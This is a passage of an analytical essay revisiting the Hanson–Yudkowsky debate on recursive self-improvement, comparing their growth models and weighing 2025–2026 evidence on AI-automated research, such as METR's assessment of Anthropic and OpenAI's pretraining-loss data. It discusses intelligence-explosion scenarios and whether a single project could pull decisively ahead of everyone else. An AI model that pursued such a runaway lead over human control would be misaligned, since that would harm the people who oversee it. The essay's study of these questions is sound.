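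The next day, in *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky argued that passing a nearby test is not enough either, because rival concepts may pass the same test and still lead to different predictions about the future. His example came from endogenous growth theory, in which some economists had proposed that people produce new ideas by combining old ones. Combining *N* ideas three at a time gives *N*!/(3!(*N* − 3)!) combinations, which is 161,700 for a hundred ideas and about 166 million for a thousand. The economists then pointed out that nobody could explore so many, so progress depends on how many people are exploring.

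But once there are more ideas than people can explore, the formula has no further effect on the forecast. A model with any other rule that produced enough ideas would fit the same history. The data therefore support only the claim that explorers are scarce, not the account of where ideas come from, which is the part that would matter for an AI that does research.

Moore's law has the same problem. Yudkowsky described it in three ways: computing power grows exponentially with calendar time; it grows because investment rises even faster, with diminishing returns; or it grows with the amount of thinking that human researchers do. All three fit the record, because researchers have always thought at about the same speed. They would lead to different predictions if the researchers ran on the latest chips.

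### What counts as vetted

Hanson asked in the comments whether this meant that growth theory was useless, or no better than any other source of abstractions. He complained again that Yudkowsky was asking people to believe untested theories of his own. He added that he had asked only for vetted abstractions, which is a lower standard than "verified", the word Yudkowsky had used.

Hanson also questioned Yudkowsky's claim that natural selection had met no diminishing returns as it improved brains. Yudkowsky's evidence was that human brains are only four times as large as chimpanzees' and had apparently not taken anything like a thousand times as much selection to produce. Hanson thought this "far from sufficient", and he was right. The same facts would also fit an account in which brains improved only slightly but crossed the threshold for language, after which people accumulated knowledge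 over many generations, so Yudkowsky's abstraction is underconstrained by his own definition.

Yudkowsky then asked whether Moore's law would have continued at the same pace if, by 1970, computers had been able to run the equivalent of a human researcher in real time. He also asked which vetted abstractions Hanson would use to decide. Hanson pointed him to a growth model he had written in 1998. After reading it, Yudkowsky asked, "How many new assumptions, exactly, are fatal?" He wanted to know why a model with fewer additions would not count as vetted if economists' tools still did after Hanson added intelligent machines to them.

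A commenter called Steve suggested weighing several models by how likely each was to be right. Hanson replied that vetting is a matter of degree and that he had no rule against using unvetted concepts. He only wanted people's confidence in a concept to depend on how well it had been vetted and how far the new case was from the cases it had been tested on. This is a reasonable answer, but it limits what his complaint can achieve. If Yudkowsky's model is poorly vetted, it should receive less weight, but how much less depends on how well the alternatives apply to machines that do research.

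### Hanson's growth model

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which output depends on general technology, labor, computers and other capital. Machines that can replace people count as labor. In his example, the weights on labor, computers and other capital are 25%, 2% and 50%. They add up to less than 100%, so expanding all three together brings diminishing returns. The human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1%, and the price of computers halves every two years.

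This economy grows by 4.3% a year, doubling every 16 years, until machines can replace people. It then grows by 45% a year, doubling every 18 months. Growth speeds up mainly because labor is no longer limited to the growth rate of the human population, and investors can add to it as fast as falling computer prices make that worthwhile.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had modeled only cheaper workers and had never considered ones who think faster. He added that Moore's law was exogenous in the model, meaning that computer prices fall at a fixed rate however fast the economy grows. Hanson replied that he had used one of the simplest endogenous models, "learning by doing", in which productivity rises with practice. Each was partly right, since the paper never discusses thinking speed and its main model has exogenous prices, but a short section on variations uses learning by doing.

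In that variation, Hanson chose parameters that reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time, and then let machines take over a little of the work. When the weight on human labor falls from 25% to 24.1%, the doubling time drops to 13 months. At 24%, growth cannot stay steady and keeps accelerating. Hanson set this result aside to keep his estimates conservative.

A standard tool of growth economics, applied to intelligent machines, had therefore produced the kind of runaway that Hanson accused Yudkowsky of getting from unvetted concepts. This is poor evidence that a runaway will happen, because a change of a tenth of a percentage point should not make the difference between a 13-month doubling time and endless acceleration. But it does show that using vetted tools does not rule out a runaway. Hanson had to choose between the two versions of his model, and he did so out of caution rather than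 by how well each fit the data.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky presented his rival model on 5 December in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He began with the objection that chip engineers already use computers, so Moore's law already contributes to its own progress. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use computers ten years out of date, the doubling time would rise from 18 months to perhaps 19, and that computers from ten years in the future would cut it to perhaps 17. If so, the feedback is weak. It would be strong if the engineers were emulations running on the chips they designed, because every improvement would speed up their thinking.

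Let *s* be the research time that the engineers experience and *t* the calendar time. Computing power grows exponentially with research, as e^*s*. Since the engineers think as fast as their computers run, experienced time passes at the rate d*s*/d*t* = e^*s*. If both times start at zero, the solution is e^*s* = 1/(1 − *t*). Computing power doubles when *t* reaches one half, doubles again at three quarters, and becomes infinite at *t* = 1. With an ordinary doubling time of 18 months, one unit of *t* is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

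| Doubling | Researchers at human speed | Researchers on their own chips | Yudkowsky's stepwise version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Second | 18 months | 6.5 months | 9 months |
| Third | 18 months | 3.2 months | 4.5 months |
| All later doublings together | no limit | 3.2 months | 4.5 months |

The last column follows a simplified description in the post, in which the engineers get faster chips only when each doubling is complete. Under that assumption, the process takes 36 months instead of 26.

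Nobody can do infinite computing in a finite time, and Yudkowsky wrote that the curve would hold only as long as Moore's law would otherwise have stayed exponential. If chip designers at human speed would have been stuck for ten years, the emulations would be stuck for ten years of their own time, or about two weeks of calendar time at 256 times human speed. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and thought it left out the most interesting possibility, minds that are better designed and not just faster.

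Yudkowsky's notation made the model harder to discuss because he used *y* for two different quantities. In the post's derivation, *y* is experienced time. In the comments, and again three days later, he wrote ordinary Moore's law as *y* = e^*t*, where *y* must be computing power, and went directly to d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, where *y* must be experienced time. A reader who takes *y* to be computing power throughout will calculate computing power as −ln(1 − *t*) instead of 1/(1 − *t*). With 1% of the time left, that gives 4.6 instead of 100.

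Because of the confusion, Hanson and Yudkowsky seem to have missed a point of agreement. Hanson suggested that "adding a recursion" might mean adding one more power to the growth equation, and Yudkowsky could not see how. But Hanson's description was correct. If *P* is computing power, ordinary Moore's law is d*P*/d*t* = *P*, and the self-speeding version is d*P*/d*t* = *P*², which has one more power of *P*.

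Yudkowsky also conceded too much. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he wrote that with sublinear returns "the recursified version will be slower than the original." But if the researchers in his scenario start at human speed and chips never get worse, they will always have done at least as much research as ordinary engineers would have by the same date. Sublinear returns can therefore make the gain small, but not negative.

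### Hanson's objections to the model

Hanson objected first that the model includes only how fast each worker thinks. Economists who use a single number for labor normally mean it to combine the number of workers, their hours, their training and their speed. Intel weighs all of these against wages, so a model with only speed "misses an awful lot".

Yudkowsky reasonably replied that a company with chips a hundred times as fast could run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or choose any mix of the two. It would choose whichever produced the most progress, so leaving out the other options can only make the model underestimate progress. Hanson accepted that research might respond to speed in its own way. However, Yudkowsky's argument works only if everything else that research needs speeds up too, and he had assumed that robots and sensors would keep pace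 with the chips. If an experiment or the construction of a factory still takes a year, faster thinking will not shorten it.

He also objected that the model omits diminishing returns. In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, Hanson gave examples of feedback loops that had not led to explosive growth. Better transport, for instance, allows more specialization, which improves transport. He thought returns diminish because people make the easy improvements first. He compared Yudkowsky's argument to a business plan in which half of the models predict billions in profit. Investors are right to doubt such a plan, since very few companies earn that much.

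How much this matters depends on how quickly research gets harder. In the stepwise version, if each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the one before, the doublings take 18 months, 13.5 months, 10 months and so on, and an endless series of them still fits into six years. If each takes twice as much research, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes 18 months. If each takes three times as much, progress slows. Whether growth is runaway or ordinary depends on this multiplier, but neither man estimated it. Hanson's comparison with startups gives some reason to expect effects that mute growth, but Yudkowsky answered that many limits on companies, such as bad incentives, regulation and the difficulty of managing large organizations, would not apply to a single mind.

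### Where each man located the disagreement

On 8 December, in *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson populated the future with "opaque agents", black boxes that resemble humans except that they cost less. Yudkowsky wanted to look inside them and ask what happens when someone makes the brain larger, faster or better designed. He argued that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, and that four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human. He suspected that the complaint about vetting was not Hanson's real reason for disagreeing. He thought that if people compared the two growth models without knowing their conclusions, his own would look at least as well supported by experience.

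Hanson replied that most readers could not judge this but specialists in growth could. They discussed finding a referee, and Hanson proposed his colleague Garrett Jones, an economist who studied intelligence and growth and had already read and liked Hanson's paper. An expert on growth could have checked the equations, but Yudkowsky doubted that economists' norms would help with minds unlike ours, because economists had experience only with humans.

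Hanson had given his own diagnosis a day earlier, in *Wrapping Up*. He found Yudkowsky's growth mathematics unpersuasive, but wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". He distinguished an AI's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modules it accumulates. He argued that if AIs improve mostly by gaining content, and developers share content through common standards, the whole industry might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. A single project would need a long run of powerful insights into architecture to win. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough.

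Yudkowsky had argued on 3 December that improvements would stay local because AI programs with different designs could not exchange what they had learned. The programs of 2008 sometimes shared raw data but almost never learned content. Hanson answered that this was true of academics, who like to try new designs, but that commercial developers work much harder to match standards. Both were describing the software of their time, so on this point, at least, they could check their claims by observation. They could not use Yudkowsky's model of self-speeding researchers to settle it, because the whole economy in that model runs on the chips and every project speeds up together.

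## How the two sets of concepts have fared since 2009

### From abstractions to rates of return

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the new world than the first farmers and industrialists did in their time. The audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. On his blog, Hanson gave this result little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such votes. He wrote that the dispute depended on how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If a few big ones remain, a team that builds one into an AI might use that AI to find the next and leave everyone else behind.

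That summer Hanson also questioned where Yudkowsky's main abstraction, intelligence, came from. In a parody called "The Betterness Explosion", he imagined a theory of "betterness" that would let people improve anything, including their own ability to improve things. "Betterness" is plainly a summary of many unrelated qualities, and Hanson suspected that "intelligence" is too. This was a better challenge than his comparison with the fossil record, because AI researchers could hope to test whether one method produces many skills or each skill needs its own.

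Yudkowsky restated his case in a 2013 technical report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". He described the central issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind improves by spending its thinking on larger, faster or better designed minds. He discussed evidence from human evolution, Moore's law and chess programs, and proposed that each side write down its curves for these returns and say which ones history had ruled out. Hanson had asked for something like this in 2008. Focusing on returns also gave the two men a quantity to argue about that someone might one day measure, which their choice between classes of past events had not provided.

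### Deep learning and the demand for predictions

The leading AI systems then arrived by a route neither man had expected. Hanson had thought brain emulations would probably come first, and Yudkowsky had expected hand-written programs. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI developers use many techniques, but mostly to harness the simpler and less interpretable process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. In Yudkowsky's terms, the training procedure is the meta level and the trained network is its product. For years human engineers designed the procedure, so the meta level stayed largely protected while AI became far more capable.

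Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that the speed of this progress supported him. In 2017 the company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against such speed, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did" on the spectrum between Hanson's views and his own. Hanson replied that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that the important question was how many of them a general intelligence would need. He was right that we can't tell this from a single game. It is harder to dismiss language models this way, since they handle hundreds of subjects after one course of training. But AlphaGo Zero is no evidence for recursive self-improvement, because it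 got better at playing Go, not at designing Go programs.

In 2021 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, reopened the dispute over testing. By his own summary, he told Yudkowsky that recursive self-improvement was a powerful abstraction, but such abstractions become much messier in the real world. He thought Yudkowsky had overlooked this and therefore expected a jump from very little self-improvement to a great deal, with little time in between for people to learn and prepare. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed self-improvement would be how AI reached human-level generality. His reply addresses the charge that deep learning refuted him, but not Ngo's point about the time in between, since people have now had several years to study AI systems of intermediate ability.

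Ngo also asked what new predictions had come from expected utility theory, which describes an agent as weighing outcomes by their value and probability. Yudkowsky relied heavily on this theory by then. He answered that deep theories rarely yield new predictions, because people have usually made the same ones already from shallower theories, such as the prediction that people will want some things more than others. He added that natural selection and humans are the only two large bodies of evidence about general optimization, and that anyone who doesn't reason from them will end up using some other theory without admitting it. The last point is fair. But if shallower theories predict the same observations, those observations leave his theory underconstrained by the standard he set in 2008.

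Yudkowsky made some forecasts in that exchange. He said he would not be surprised by online companions that hold impressively humanlike conversations, and these now exist. He also expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars became a commercial product, but companies now sell rides in them. Both forecasts rested largely on his view that regulation holds back most technologies, so they test his theory of optimization only slightly.

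Hanson has kept asking for tested concepts. He probably wrote *Vet Abstractions*, a post on Overcoming Bias, after GPT-4's release in March 2023, since a reader mentions it in the comments. His main criticism of discussions of AI risk in the post is that they use unvetted abstractions. He argues that educated people trust abstractions too much because they gain status by using them fluently, and that academics at least challenge and test theirs. He suggests trying an abstract claim on examples or checking it against the results of related abstractions, but he thinks there is no general method.

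The post does not apply these checks to any claim about AI, and one reader of Overcoming Bias asked which abstractions it referred to. Another objected that respected experts ran medicine before the twentieth century and got most of it wrong, so a community's approval means little unless its members can check their ideas against data. This is a good reply to Hanson's earlier appeal to the thousands of researchers who had vetted growth economics, because they had tested it on many economies but on none in which machines did the research.

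Hanson's forecast has become somewhat less dramatic. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary in which he expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries, lasting about a decade, after which the world economy might double "every few months or faster". In 2008 he had predicted a doubling time of a week to a month. He still gives the present doubling time as fifteen years, so neither forecast can be tested yet.

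### Growth economics inside AI research

Since 2008 researchers have applied growth theory to AI research itself and have tried to measure how quickly that research gets harder. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Let *A* be the level of software, meaning how much AI can accomplish with a given amount of computing, and let *E* be the effort that goes into research. Leaving out a constant,

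d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The number β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The number λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below one if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as good, the same computers can do twice as much research, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *E* gives d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β+λ), and dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *A*^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β. Growth therefore accelerates when the ratio λ/β, which researchers call *r*, exceeds one. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, as these illustrative values show:

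| β | λ | *r* = λ/β | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 115% |

The first row is Yudkowsky's 2008 model of researchers who run on their own chips, in which research never gets harder. Hanson's objection that people make the easy improvements first amounts to saying that β is above zero. The second row shows that growth can accelerate even when β is above zero, but that the acceleration can be modest. If the first doubling took a year, software would double about seven times in five years, compared with five times at a steady rate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also assumes that returns worsen as software approaches its physical limits, which further limits the acceleration. So *r* could exceed one without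 an AI going FOOM.

To estimate *r*, researchers usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This follows from the equation, because steady growth requires β times the first rate to equal λ times the second. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. A lot of the probability lies above one, but the ranges are very wide and extend below it. The main weakness is that the available measures of both research input and software efficiency are poor.

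Growth in computing power can also inflate the estimates. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. AI companies have kept enlarging their runs, so they see gains they would miss if their computing power stayed fixed. In his invented example, a company finds its new methods 3.3 times as efficient as last year's at the new scale, but only 2.5 times as efficient at the old one. He thinks the real bias is small because companies probably measure progress every few months. But small biases matter because *r* is so close to one. The correction in his example lowers the yearly growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would reduce an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9.

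Another difficulty is that research needs experiments as well as thought. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore splits research effort into labor and the computing used in experiments. *Estimating the substitutability between compute and cognitive labor in AI research* explains that if labor is a poor substitute for computing, effort reaches a ceiling however much labor AI supplies. Growth then may not accelerate even if λ/β is above one.

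In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. He separates gains in capability, which let AI take over a larger share of research tasks, from gains in efficiency, which let it do more of the tasks it has already taken over with the same computing power. He finds that, with computing power and human labor fixed, progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough, and that neither can make up for the other. Recent data suggest that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is "on the knife-edge". When he ran the model many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, progress accelerated by itself in 49% of the runs. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty in the result, accounting for 45% of it.

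These estimates all have the problem Yudkowsky described in *The Weak Inside View*. They come largely from years when people did the research, and nobody knows whether β and λ would stay the same when AI does it. An AI might lose less to duplicated work than a thousand human researchers do, or a thousand copies of the same AI might all have the same idea.

### The acceleration of 2026

By 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of this research. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

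METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how much this had sped Anthropic up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

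Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a doubling of speed without faster growth in computing is evidence against the strictest view of bottlenecks, on which extra labor hardly helps. He notes that a milder version is still possible, in which computing stops the speedup only at several times today's pace. He moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion but thought it "could still go either way".

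In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's speedup. He observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from this training later, since its progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some independent support to the first part of this account. It found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures of capability, but none on the fourth, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's speedup came from a single good method and need not continue the way a feedback loop might.

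OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models that the company tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

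The slow period was slow only for pretraining, however, so AI did not start improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the general point that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also published his company's loss curve. Neither company's curve is enough to calculate *r*, which also requires knowing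 how much research effort went into the improvement.

The change of pace could also have happened without feedback from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once, which would produce the same bend in the curve. Telling the two explanations apart will take more data, because the gains from a backlog of research would run out, while a feedback loop should keep the loss falling quickly.

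Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. That includes Yudkowsky, who had never claimed his methods could make such precise predictions, and the economists, whose equation describes how fast *A* grows but not what an AI can do at a given level of *A*.

### Speed and locality

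An acceleration driven by AI research would fit both Yudkowsky's account and Hanson's class of sudden speedups, so faster progress does not show which past events AI resembles. Growth rates also do not show whether the progress is local, since *A* in the equation above could stand for the software of one company or of the whole industry.

The record so far looks more like Hanson's picture. According to nostalgebraist, a speedup let OpenAI overtake its rivals, and a later one let Anthropic catch up and take the lead. But neither company had automated all of its research, so this does not test what would happen to a project that had.

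Hanson had also expected AI to improve more through content that developers can share than through insights into architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data is a kind of content, this supports Hanson. However, the comparison starts two years after the invention of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all modern language models, so it leaves out the most important recent insight into architecture. It also covers only public methods, so it does not measure how much companies gain from data and designs they keep to themselves.

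It is hard to judge from outside how well AI developers can keep their discoveries secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently thinks that rivals could use its discoveries if they learned of them, as Hanson expected, and that secrecy can delay those rivals. A lone project would need that delay to last until its lead was too large to close.
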